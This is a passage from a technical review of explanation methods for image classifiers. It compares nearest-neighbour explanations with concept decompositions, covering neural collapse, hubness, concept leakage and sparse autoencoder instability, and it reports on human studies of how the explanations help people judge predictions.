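In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described a change in the last layer that they called neural collapse. If training continues after a network classifies its training examples correctly, each class's representations tend to converge on their average. The class averages become equally far apart, and each class's weights line up with its average.

This clustering makes classification simple, but it means last-layer neighbours reveal little beyond the class. Suppose every training zebra lies within 0.01 of the zebra average and a new photograph lies 0.5 from that average. All the training zebras are then between 0.49 and 0.51 from the photograph. The search still returns the nearest five, but they are hardly nearer than the other zebras. If one of them shows a similar pose, a viewer may wrongly conclude that the search returned it because of its pose.

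The low subclass score for the last hidden layer is what one would expect if the networks had partly collapsed, but Hanawa and colleagues did not measure collapse. Collapse could also help explain why neighbours' labels agreed best with the network at the last layer in Yadav and Chaudhuri's experiment. As the classes separate, neighbours' labels match the network's prediction more often, and the individual neighbours become less informative.

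Multiplying by the weights can't restore distinctions that the last layer has lost. An earlier layer may still have them, but it also contains more information that later layers discard, so the grass problem returns. A developer can check for collapse by comparing the spread of distances within a class with the distances between classes. If the spread within a class is tiny, the developer can treat the order of neighbours as meaningless.

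### Neighbours that depend on scale

A network can give the same predictions with its activations scaled differently. Suppose the layer before the toy representation triples the stripes values, and the final weight on stripes falls from 3 to 1. Every photograph's score stays the same, but the ordinary distance to the query rises from 0.71 to 2.10 for B and from 1.81 to 1.83 for C, while A stays at 1.70. A therefore replaces B as the nearest neighbour, and it also replaces B under cosine similarity.

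Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analyse this problem in recommender systems. Their models learn a vector a for each user and a vector b for each item, such as a film, and predict the user's interest from the dot product. For any non-zero numbers d₁, d₂ and so on:

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … = (d₁a₁)(b₁/d₁) + (d₂a₂)(b₂/d₂) + …

Multiplying each user coordinate by a number d and dividing the matching item coordinate by the same d leaves the predictions unchanged, but using different d's for different coordinates changes the angles between the items. Training usually adds a penalty on large values to prevent overfitting. If the penalty applies only to the products of the user and item values, every set of d's does equally well in training. In an extreme case, one choice of d's makes the cosine similarity between every two different items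 zero. If the penalty applies to the user and item vectors separately, the cosine similarities are unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

To illustrate this, they simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items that belonged to five known groups. Different scalings greatly changed which items appeared similar, even when none of the scalings was extreme. Their proofs cover only linear models. They expect the same problem or a worse one in deep networks, because different layers may have different penalties, but they did not test any.

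*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem comes from training without a fixed vector length. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so the two measures give the same neighbours. Bouhsine also claims that rescaling the coordinates cannot then keep all the vectors at length 1. This is true of most large collections of vectors, but his proof has a gap. For example, two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are at right angles. Multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.5.

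Steck and colleagues and Bouhsine disagree less than their titles suggest. Both blame the freedom in the learned vectors rather than cosine similarity itself, and both suggest training with cosine similarity. Bouhsine concedes that scaling the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't solve the problem, and that deep networks set their scales in ways that are hard to see. The same problem affects most explanations of an existing classifier, because the developer chooses the distance after training.

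This rescaling does not affect a search by contributions, since the query's stripes contribute 2.7 either way (3 × 0.9 or 1 × 2.7). That is a better reason to search by contributions than high agreement with the network's labels. Training with vectors of length 1 would not by itself solve the grass problem, because a classifier can still ignore a direction.

Cosine similarity can also reflect how common a word is. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) reports a regression on 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning. Each doubling of a word's frequency was associated with a drop of about 0.01 in cosine similarity. At that rate, if one word is 1,000 times as common as another, the similarity between its uses would be about 0.1 lower, even though the meanings match equally well for both words.

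### Examples that turn up everywhere

Some training examples appear in a great many lists of neighbours. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, call this effect hubness. They count an example's k-occurrences, the number of times it is among the k nearest neighbours of other points. The average count must be k, because each point has k neighbours. But Radovanović and colleagues (2009) had already shown that as the number of dimensions grows, the counts become very uneven and a few points, the hubs, get extremely high ones. Since the average is fixed, many other examples must appear rarely or never.

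Hubs arise from high dimensionality together with the presence of a centre in the data, according to the summary of this work in Criteo AI Lab's *On Nearest Neighbors and Hubs in High-Dimensional Data*. A short formula shows why a central position helps. If m is the average of all the queries, then for a training example x:

average squared distance from x to the queries = ‖x − m‖² + spread of the queries around m

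The spread of the queries is the same for every training example, so examples near the centre are closer to the queries on average. This matters little in two or three dimensions, because a query usually has some training examples very close to it. In hundreds of dimensions, most examples are at roughly the same distance from a query, so a small advantage can make a central example a nearest neighbour of many queries.

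A hub is therefore a poor explanation of any one prediction. If the same photograph of a grey horse appears beside 500 queries, we learn very little about the 501st query from seeing it there too. The relationship is also asymmetric, since a hub can be a near neighbour of hundreds of points but has only k nearest neighbours of its own.

Activations in a trained network are often strongly correlated, so a representation with 512 of them may vary in far fewer directions. The number of activations therefore doesn't determine how severe hubness will be. Developers can measure hubness by running a few thousand held-out inputs through the search and counting how often each training example appears in the results. They can then show that count beside the example, or adjust the distances so that two points count as close only if each is unusually near the other. Adjusting the distances changes the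 neighbours, so developers would need to repeat any earlier checks on the search. Cosine similarity prevents an example from ranking highly just because its vector is long, but an example that points in the average direction can still become a hub.

### Distant and mislabelled neighbours

Multiplying by the weights can make it harder to notice when even the nearest neighbours are unlike the query. Suppose a new photograph has the same stripes and body values as the toy query but a grass value of 20, ten times the highest in the training data. Its nearest training example is about 18 away by ordinary distance, which should warn readers that the photograph is unlike the training data, but its distance to A is zero when measured by contributions.

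Both distances are right, because the network gives the new photograph and A the same score, and the new photograph is also unlike anything the network saw in training. The strange grass value is a warning that the earlier layers may not have measured stripes properly either. A careful display would rank examples by contributions but also report the ordinary distance and, for comparison, how far held-out examples usually are from their nearest neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel's credibility score can serve as a similar warning.

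An example can also seem close because the data leave out what sets it apart. Dodge discusses a car insurer that explains a customer's price by describing a driver who matches her in age, mileage, experience and night driving. The records don't include either driver's alcohol consumption or taste for risk. If they did, a different driver might be nearest. The network didn't have this information either, so the comparison may still describe the network accurately, but it gives a weaker reason to believe the customer will have an accident.

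Wrong labels cause a different problem, and longer lists of neighbours are more likely to contain them. If 5% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, a list of five neighbours has a 23% chance of including at least one, and a list of ten has a 40% chance. If someone had labelled zebra A "horse" by mistake, the search by contributions would return a perfect match labelled "horse" as the explanation for the prediction "zebra".

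Showing the network's prediction for each neighbour exposes the labelling error if the network still classifies A as a zebra. But a large network can memorise wrong labels during training. It would then predict "horse" for A, and the last layer might place A among the horses. A could then appear as a neighbour of real horses, with its label and prediction both "horse", and only someone who looked at the picture would see that it shows a zebra.

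## How faithful are concept decompositions to the network?

A concept decomposition avoids the mistake that put horse B at the top of the toy query's list of neighbours, because it gives grass a contribution of zero. But this advantage depends on having vectors for the concepts that the network uses. Suppose the developer has vectors for body and grass but none for stripes:

| Term | Contribution |
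|---|---|
| Body | +1.0 |
| Grass | 0 |
| Bias | −2.5 |
| Named concepts and bias | −1.5 |
| Residual | +2.7 |
| Total | 1.2 |

The named concepts and the bias predict "horse", although the network predicts "zebra". They also give zebra A and horse B the same score, −1.5, so they can't explain how the network tells the two animals apart.

A user who sees only the named concepts is no better off than one who sees a picture of horse B. But the developer can find out what went wrong, because the residual contributes 2.7, more than any named concept. A list of neighbours has no such figure for what it leaves out. The developer needs to check the residual's contribution rather than its length, because here the residual determines the prediction even though it makes up only 15% of the representation's squared length.

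### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja turn this kind of check into a measure of faithfulness, which they call SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness). It applies to methods that discover their own concepts. Such a method gives each image an amount of each concept, and gives each concept an importance for each class. The surrogate multiplies the two and adds up the results:

surrogate logit for a class = sum over the class's concepts of (importance × amount)

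Kumar and Ahuja compare the surrogate's output with the network's using two measures. The first is the average absolute difference between the logits across all classes. The second is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, which ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1. In the toy case without stripes, a score of 1.2 corresponds to a 77% probability of "zebra" and a score of −1.5 to 18%, so the second measure is 0.59.

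The surrogate is deliberately simple because it represents the arithmetic that readers must do in their heads to get from the explanation to the prediction. If that step needs a second neural network, readers still don't know how the concepts led to the output.

Many earlier papers instead delete concepts in order of importance and measure how quickly the prediction degrades. Kumar and Ahuja object that setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely and may disturb other concepts. The altered representation may also be unlike that of any real image, and networks can respond erratically to such inputs. This last objection matters little at the last layer, where the logit is a weighted sum however unusual the representation is, but it matters more at earlier layers.

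Two other measures rebuild the representation from the concepts and apply the network's last layer to the result. One comes from ICE, which uses matrix factorisation as CRAFT does, and the other from ConceptSHAP, which trains a small network to do the rebuilding. Kumar and Ahuja consider both too complicated. That criticism seems unfair to ICE's measure when the rebuilding is a weighted sum of the concepts, because applying the class's weights then gives exactly the contributions cᵢ(w · vᵢ).

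Their better objection is that neither measure uses the importance scores that users see. They showed this on a ResNet-50 they had trained to recognise the 101 kinds of object in the Caltech-101 dataset. They began with a perfect explanation, in which each class's own weight vector was its only concept. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally replaced the concept vectors as well. A sound measure's score should worsen at each step.

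| Explanation | ICE's measure: same top class | ConceptSHAP's measure: same top class | SURF: same top class | SURF: distance between probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 100% | 9.0% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random importances and concepts | 3.3% | 97.6% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

Random importances did not change ICE's measure, and the completely random explanation scored highest on ConceptSHAP's. Agreement on the top class is also as weak a test for concepts as it was for neighbours, since the SURF columns show that the surrogate picked the network's top class for 97.5% of images even with random importances.

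Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods on the same network, allowing each five concepts per class:

| Method | How it finds concepts | Logit error | Distance between probabilities | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | Non-negative matrix factorisation | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | Non-negative matrix factorisation | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
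| ConceptSHAP | Training vectors to preserve accuracy | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | Groups of directions for each concept | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | As MCD, but from image segments | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | One dictionary for all classes | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. One likely cause is that most of the methods derive a class's concepts only from images of that class, so the concepts describe other images badly. Another is that the concepts leave out part of the representation, as in the toy case. MCD accounts for the whole representation by adding a remainder that nobody can interpret, but Kumar and Ahuja set this remainder to zero because it can't form part of an explanation.

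However, the scores also depend on how each method defines importance. ICE's importances come from TCAV and CRAFT's are Sobol indices, and neither is a weight that converts the amount of a concept into a share of the logit. For MCD and HU-MCD, the researchers multiplied the class's weights by the concept's direction, which does give such a weight. CRAFT can fairly be defended as a method for ranking concepts, not for splitting the logit into a sum, but its low score is still a useful warning to anyone who reads its percentages as shares of the prediction.

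The sparse autoencoder did best on this network although it was small, with 505 concept vectors, five of them active at a time. FaCT's autoencoder is far larger, and its concepts' contributions add up to the logit by design. On two other image classifiers, the small autoencoder had low logit errors of 0.47 and 0.35, but its top class matched the network's for only 62% and 72% of images. For a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, the autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average, which is not trivial given that the network's own estimates were off by an average of 5.14 years.

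Finding more concepts doesn't reliably make a decomposition more faithful. CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP improved only slightly or got worse, while MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off.

### Readable concepts and a looser fit

Reporting concepts as present or absent, rather than as amounts, makes them easier to read but loses information. A photograph with 0.6 of stripes and 0.6 of body gets a toy score of 1.8 + 0.6 − 2.5 = −0.1, so the network predicts "horse". Rounding both amounts up to 1 gives 3 + 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, which would mean "zebra".

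In *UFO*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off on a ResNet18 scene classifier. They fitted explanations with 16 or 32 concepts to its outputs, using ADE20k, a collection of images in which people labelled objects and parts. In the least readable version, each concept was an unrestricted number computed from the representation. Replacing these numbers with people's yes-or-no labels for the image, the most readable version, raised the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the network's from 0.93 to 4.20 for indoor and outdoor scenes, from 1.26 to 2.95 for 16 groups of scenes, and from 2.20 to 4.12 for individual scenes.

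The trade-off isn't smooth. A version that expressed concepts as probabilities, which should be in the middle for readability, had a distance of 6.79 for indoor and outdoor scenes, worse than the yes-or-no labels. Another weakness of the yes-or-no version is that it ignores the representation entirely. It describes how the network's outputs vary with people's labels, so it could match the outputs well without reflecting how the network computed them.

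The choice also affects which concepts appear. With yes-or-no labels, the three most important concepts for "bedroom" were bed, building (which counted against it) and pillow when the researchers fitted the explanation to all the network's scores. When they fitted it only to the predicted class, the three were cap, buffet and saucepan. Across all the versions, two explanations of the same individual scene typically shared one of their ten most important concepts. This overlap somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the researchers drew up a separate list of candidate concepts for each level of readability, but the two bedroom explanations used the same list. A neighbour search has a similar weakness, since searching a different layer can return examples that suggest a different reason for the prediction.

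### Concepts borrowed from other images

A neighbour search uses the network's own training data, but labelled concepts usually come from a separate probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters by explaining the same scene classifier with two of them, ADE20k and Pascal.

The explanations differed greatly. For an ice hockey arena, the important concepts included a goal and an ice rink with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. NetDissect, which names single neurons after the concepts that activate them, also gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names with the two datasets. One neuron was "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

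They then trained TCAV concept vectors for 32 concepts on each dataset. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, so they were almost at right angles. Yet each set recognised its concepts reasonably well within its own dataset. This can happen because many directions can separate the same two groups of images in a representation with hundreds of activations. A class's weights may align with one direction and point away from another, in which case "chair" would support the prediction with one probe dataset and count against it with the other.

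Part of the difference may be sampling noise. Comparing vectors from two random halves of one dataset would show how much. The datasets also differ in content. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, for example, so a "dog" vector could easily reflect different surroundings in each. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data, though they admit few suitable collections exist.

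### Concepts that are harder than the class

If a network recognises a bathroom by first recognising a toilet, toilets should be at least as easy to recognise as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear classifiers to detect concepts from the activations of a standard image network. They scored concepts and classes by average precision, adjusted for how common each was. The score is higher when images that contain the concept or class rank above those that don't.

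| Probe dataset | Median score for concepts | Median score for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden (scenes) | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 2.3% | 65.9% |

They also looked at the five largest concepts in Interpretable Basis Decomposition's explanation of each of ten scenes. For every scene, at least one concept was harder to recognise than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

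Ramaswamy and colleagues go too far in arguing that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. Many unreliable clues can add up to a reliable answer. If 11 independent clues are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 92% of the time. A network could therefore recognise bathrooms from objects that are individually hard to recognise. The classes also had an advantage, because a whole network had learned to recognise them. A low score is stronger evidence that the concept vector is inaccurate than that the network doesn't use the concept. If the "screen door" vector rarely identifies screen doors, the contribution credited to screen doors probably comes from something else.

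Nearest-neighbour explanations don't have this problem, because showing photographs doesn't require training a detector. However, they don't provide a score for the viewer's guess about what the photographs have in common.

People also find long lists of concepts difficult. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people recruited online to mark the concepts present in a series of images. Those given 8 concepts found 71.7% of the ones present and took a median of 17.4 seconds per image. Those given 32 found 56.8% and took 46.2 seconds. When participants chose between explanations of different lengths, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64.

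Showing only the eight largest concept contributions makes an explanation readable, but the user then doesn't see the other concepts or the residual. The display can at least give their combined contribution.

### Concepts that are not directions

So far, each concept has had a direction, even if the method sometimes found the wrong one. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that a network may represent a concept clearly without giving it any single direction. Suppose a network places four animals at the corners of a square:

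| Animal | Position | Striped? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger | (1, 1) | yes |
| Zebra | (−1, −1) | yes |
| Lion | (1, −1) | no |
| Cow | (−1, 1) | no |

A linear last layer can classify all four animals, because a straight line can separate any one of them from the other three. But no straight line separates the striped animals from the others. Each group's average position is (0, 0), so stripes don't increase in any direction.

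Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the concept vector with a region. A representation is in the region if its total similarity to examples with the concept exceeds its total similarity to examples without it. In practice, they use a support vector classifier, which draws a similar curved boundary using fewer stored examples. Their TCAR score is the share of a class's images whose representations fall inside the region.

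They tested the method on networks that classify digits, heartbeats and birds. The curved boundaries recognised concepts in new examples much more accurately than linear ones did, especially in the later layers. The researchers also compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the true share of each class's images that showed each concept:

| Dataset | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
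| Digits (MNIST) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats (ECG) | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The accuracy results are good evidence that concepts often aren't single directions. The correlations are weaker evidence, because the comparison favours TCAR. TCAR measures whether a concept is present in a class's representations, while TCAV measures whether increasing the concept would raise the class's score. A network can represent a concept without using it in its prediction. If most horse photographs showed grass, "grass" would get a high TCAR score for horses in the toy network even though its weight is zero, while TCAV would correctly find no effect.

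Regions also depend on distances to stored examples, as nearest neighbours do, so directions that the classifier ignores can affect their boundaries. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that suitable regions don't change if all the distances stay the same, as they do when the space is rotated. The proof doesn't cover stretching one axis, which changed the toy query's nearest neighbour without changing any prediction.

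### Concept scores that carry other information

In a concept bottleneck model, the logit can be exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, with no residual. Information that the concepts should leave out may still reach the prediction inside their scores, a problem that researchers call leakage. Suppose a bottleneck model has to distinguish tigers from zebras, and "stripes" is its only concept. Both animals are striped, so the concept shouldn't help. But the first part of the model could learn to output 0.9 for tigers and 0.8 for zebras, and the second part could compute:

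tiger logit − zebra logit = 100 × stripes − 85

This gives +5 for tigers and −5 for zebras, so every prediction is correct. The concept scores also look accurate, since both are close to 1. But the explanation attributes the decision to stripes when the score actually encodes the species.

The 2025 paper *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* gives an example of leakage in which its model encodes a basketball team's name in the concept "young" to help predict "male". The paper notes that leakage is hard to detect because it doesn't directly harm performance. One test is to train two simple classifiers, one on the true concept labels and one on the model's concept scores. If the scores predict the class better than the true labels do, they must contain extra information.

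*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines two scores for this extra information. The first measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the class than the true concepts do, and the second how much more they reveal about one another. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both for four kinds of bottleneck model:

| Model | Extra information about the class | Extra information about other concepts |
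|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

These figures come from one training run of each model, so small differences may not mean much. The energy-based model leaks almost nothing because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept scores needn't explain the prediction. A low leakage score is reassuring only if the concepts determine the output.

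The concept embedding model represents each concept with a whole vector, which leaves more room for other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as a tendency of the design, and describes a stricter design that passes on only a yes or no for each concept. In the toy case, tigers and zebras would both get a yes, so the trick would stop working. The stricter design reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). With many concepts, the pattern of yeses and noes can still carry extra information.

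*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends leakage by pointing out that accuracy can fall substantially when the final step can use only the concept scores. Some models therefore give that step a bypass, an extra channel for information from the image. If the final step is a weighted sum, a separate bypass works much like a residual, because the developer can report its contribution. This seems better than letting the same information leak into a concept score labelled "stripes".

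A concept score may also respond to the wrong part of the image. A model might infer the colour of a bird's beak from its wings, for example, because the two usually go together. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that concept predictors can rely on features outside the concept's own region, even when the dataset offers no shortcuts. Using such correlations can make the concept scores more accurate, but the paper argues that it endangers the separation between concepts and classes. If the model recognises the species first and works out the beak colour from that, then "yellow beak" is not a reason for the classification.

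*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) tries to prevent this by training the model to derive each concept from the relevant region of the image. Developers can also check an existing model by covering the beak and seeing whether the score changes. With nearest-neighbour explanations, the corresponding problem is that viewers may not know which shared property made two images close. A concept explanation removes that uncertainty by naming a property, but leaves viewers worse off if the name is wrong.

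### Dictionaries that change between training runs

Sparse autoencoders find concepts without a probe dataset, but their training starts from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only these initial weights between runs. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 concept vectors on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the vectors were shared between runs. They found this inconsistency in three language models. The newer TopK autoencoders were less consistent than those trained with a penalty on large activations.

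Paulo and Belrose conclude that the vectors are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the model uses. Two developers could therefore get different explanations of the same prediction.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 concept vectors, on one layer of GPT-2, an older and smaller language model. They counted a vector as reappearing in another run if any vector in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a vector reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group in almost none. The 75% average is much better than 30%, but the models and dictionary sizes differ too much for a direct comparison.

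The unstable vectors also mattered less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed sets of stable and unstable vectors from the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured the effect on GPT-2's predictions of the next word or word fragment. They removed four times as many unstable vectors because those were active less often, but removing the stable ones still harmed the predictions far more. The unstable vectors tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. These results are averages, so an unstable vector could still be important for a particular prediction.

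One remedy is to pool the vectors from several runs, remove near-duplicates and build a new dictionary from those that reappear most often. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, after brief further training, such a dictionary reconstructed the representations almost as well as an ordinary one. This takes more computation because it requires training several autoencoders first.

A neighbour search on a fixed network has the advantage of returning the same list every time, provided that it compares the query with every stored example and that the layer, distance and k stay the same. Retraining the network could change the list, but the search itself requires no training.

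Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable vectors from different runs span much the same subspace. In the toy network, replacing the stripes vector with a striped animal vector changed how much it and the body vector each contributed, but their total stayed at 3.7. A developer whose vectors change between runs could report this combined contribution, although a user would learn less from "stripes and body together" than from "stripes".

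## Which kind of explanation helps people more?

Readers may learn nothing from an explanation even if it is faithful, so researchers also test explanations on people. The results depend on the participants' task, which might be judging whether one prediction is correct, finding out what a model relies on, or deciding whether a decision was fair. An explanation that helps with one of these tasks can do harm in another.

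### Judging one prediction

In the simplest experiments, participants see an image and the network's label for it, and decide whether the label is right. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes an early example by Kenny and colleagues, who used handwritten digits. Participants who saw nearest neighbours rated the network's errors as "less incorrect" than participants who saw none did, but neighbours didn't change the ratings of correct predictions. This could be a good sign, since labelling a badly written 4 as a 9 is an understandable mistake. It could also mean that neighbours make people too forgiving.

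Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, compared neighbours with heat maps. They asked 320 people to judge labels from ResNet-34, using either ImageNet photographs or Stanford Dogs, a set of 120 breeds. Every participant saw the predicted label and the network's confidence in it. One group saw nothing else, three groups also saw a heat map, and one saw the three closest training images from the predicted class. The table gives the average share of labels that participants judged correctly:

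| Explanation | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heat map (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, participants did best with nearest neighbours, and significantly better than with two of the three heat maps. On dogs, they did significantly worse with neighbours than with confidence alone. The last heat map is a useful control because another network produced it without any information about the classifier. Participants did about as well with it as with GradCAM, so most of GradCAM's value to them may have come from showing where the object was.

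Before each question, every participant also saw three random training images from the predicted class. The experiment therefore measured how much similar examples help people who have already seen random ones. The benefit might be larger for people who had seen no other examples.

The results also depend on the mix of images. Two-thirds of the labels in the experiment were wrong, and half of those errors came from adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the network fail. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered images, weighting each kind by how often it normally occurs. On this estimate, the group shown nearest neighbours had the highest accuracy on dogs, 82.9%. An automatic rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence scored 81.1%, and the groups shown heat maps or confidence alone did worse than the rule.

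The reversal makes sense because explanations tended to make people accept more labels, which improves accuracy when most labels are right and reduces it when most are wrong. On the adversarial dog images, where every label was wrong, participants did best when they saw only the model's confidence.

Machine-learning researchers also did better with neighbours in a small follow-up on ImageNet. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw GradCAM averaged 68.0%. These groups are too small to show how much experts benefit, but nothing in the result suggests that neighbours help only beginners.

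### Why same-class neighbours make errors look right

All three neighbours in that experiment came from the predicted class. Whether this helps depends on how different the classes look. In one case, the network labelled a photograph of a bee-eater "lorikeet". The closest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so participants could see that the label was wrong.

Dog breeds can be much harder to tell apart. If the network mistakes one breed for another that looks almost the same, the closest examples of the wrong breed will probably resemble the query, especially since the search picks the best matches from the whole class. Participants then see convincing evidence for the wrong label and no examples of the correct breed.

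A close match may be only weak evidence that a label is right. Suppose the display contains a close match for 95% of correct labels and 80% of wrong ones. Seeing a close match should then raise a viewer's belief that the label is right from 50% to only 54%. If close matches appear for just 20% of wrong labels, that belief should rise from 50% to 83%. A viewer who has never seen the competing breed can't know which case applies.

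### Matching parts of the images

One possible remedy is to show which parts of the images match. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) presents two classifiers that do this. Each starts with the 50 training images closest to the query, then reranks them using five pairs of matching patches, such as two birds' heads. The 20 best matches vote on the label. The explanation shows up to five of the images that voted for the winning label, with boxes around the matching patches.

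The researchers compared these classifiers with an ordinary ResNet-50 and with a vote among 20 whole-image neighbours. About 60 people judged each classifier's labels for photographs of birds from 200 species. Half of the labels were wrong. The last column of the table recalculates participants' accuracy for each classifier's usual error rate, assuming that people would accept and reject labels as they did in the study:

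| What participants saw | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Accuracy in the study | Accuracy at the usual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbours | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 83.0% |
| Whole-image neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 87.1% |
| Matched parts (EMD-Corr) | 84.9% | 50.3% | 67.6% | 79.7% |
| Matched parts (CHM-Corr) | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 80.6% |

People who saw matched parts caught the most errors, and people who saw whole-image neighbours caught the fewest. But the bird classifiers are right about 85% of the time, and at that rate the group with whole-image neighbours would make the fewest mistakes overall. Only that group would do better than someone who accepted every label.

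The neighbours in this experiment actually voted on the label, so the explanation was sound but incomplete. The display left out the images that voted for other labels, so participants could see the winning label's share of the vote but not which species received the rest.

Each group also judged a different classifier's labels on different images, so the groups' scores depend on more than the explanations. A cleaner comparison used the same classifiers and neighbours but hid the boxes. On birds, showing the boxes raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points for one classifier and 4.0 for the other. On ImageNet, showing them made no significant difference. People who saw no neighbours did best there, with 81.6%, compared with 75.8% for whole-image neighbours and 77.2% and 78.9% for matched parts.

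### Neighbours from several classes

Another remedy, used in *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), is to show the closest training image from each of the classes that the network ranks as most likely. In the toy case, this would put horse B beside zebra A.

They tested the idea with the same 200 bird species. Participants saw five images, either all from the predicted species or one from each of the five most likely species. Half of the sampled labels were wrong:

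| Neighbours shown | Participants | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted species only | 33 | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| Five likely species | 27 | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

Seeing alternative species helped people distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. People who saw only the predicted species accepted 91% of correct labels and 78% of wrong ones, a gap of 13 percentage points. With five species, they accepted 80% and 51%, a gap of 29 points. Greater suspicion alone would not explain this, because rejecting more labels at random would have narrowed the gap.

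Even so, showing several species would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 29% of the classifier's labels were wrong. The classifier in this study is right 88.6% of the time, so 1,000 ordinary predictions would include about 886 correct labels and 114 wrong ones. At the rates in the table, people shown several species would catch about 31 more errors but reject about 99 more correct labels. Their overall accuracy would fall from about 83% to 76%, and accepting every label would be more accurate than either.

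The method can still be useful, because missing an error can be much worse than checking a correct prediction twice, for example when a label determines a patient's treatment. On these figures, showing the alternatives is worthwhile if a missed error is more than about three times as harmful as a needless rejection. A developer could also show them only when the network is unsure, since it makes errors more often then.

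The danger of same-class neighbours is real, but one figure for it is too high. Nguyen and colleagues (2023) report that people in the earlier bird study accepted 81.5% of wrong labels. That figure matches the share of all labels, right and wrong, that people accepted when shown whole-image neighbours. They accepted about 67% of the wrong labels, which is still most of them.

### Predicting what the model will do

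A person can recognise a wrong label just by knowing about birds. To test whether people understand the model itself, researchers can ask them to predict its output. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this in the study that also measured how many concepts people can handle. Of the studies here, it comes closest to directly comparing examples with concepts.

Participants tried to work out which of four scene labels a network had given to each image. Three groups received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They marked the concepts they could see, and the interface used their answers to calculate a score for each label. A fourth group saw ten example images for each label instead.

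| Explanation | Accuracy | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

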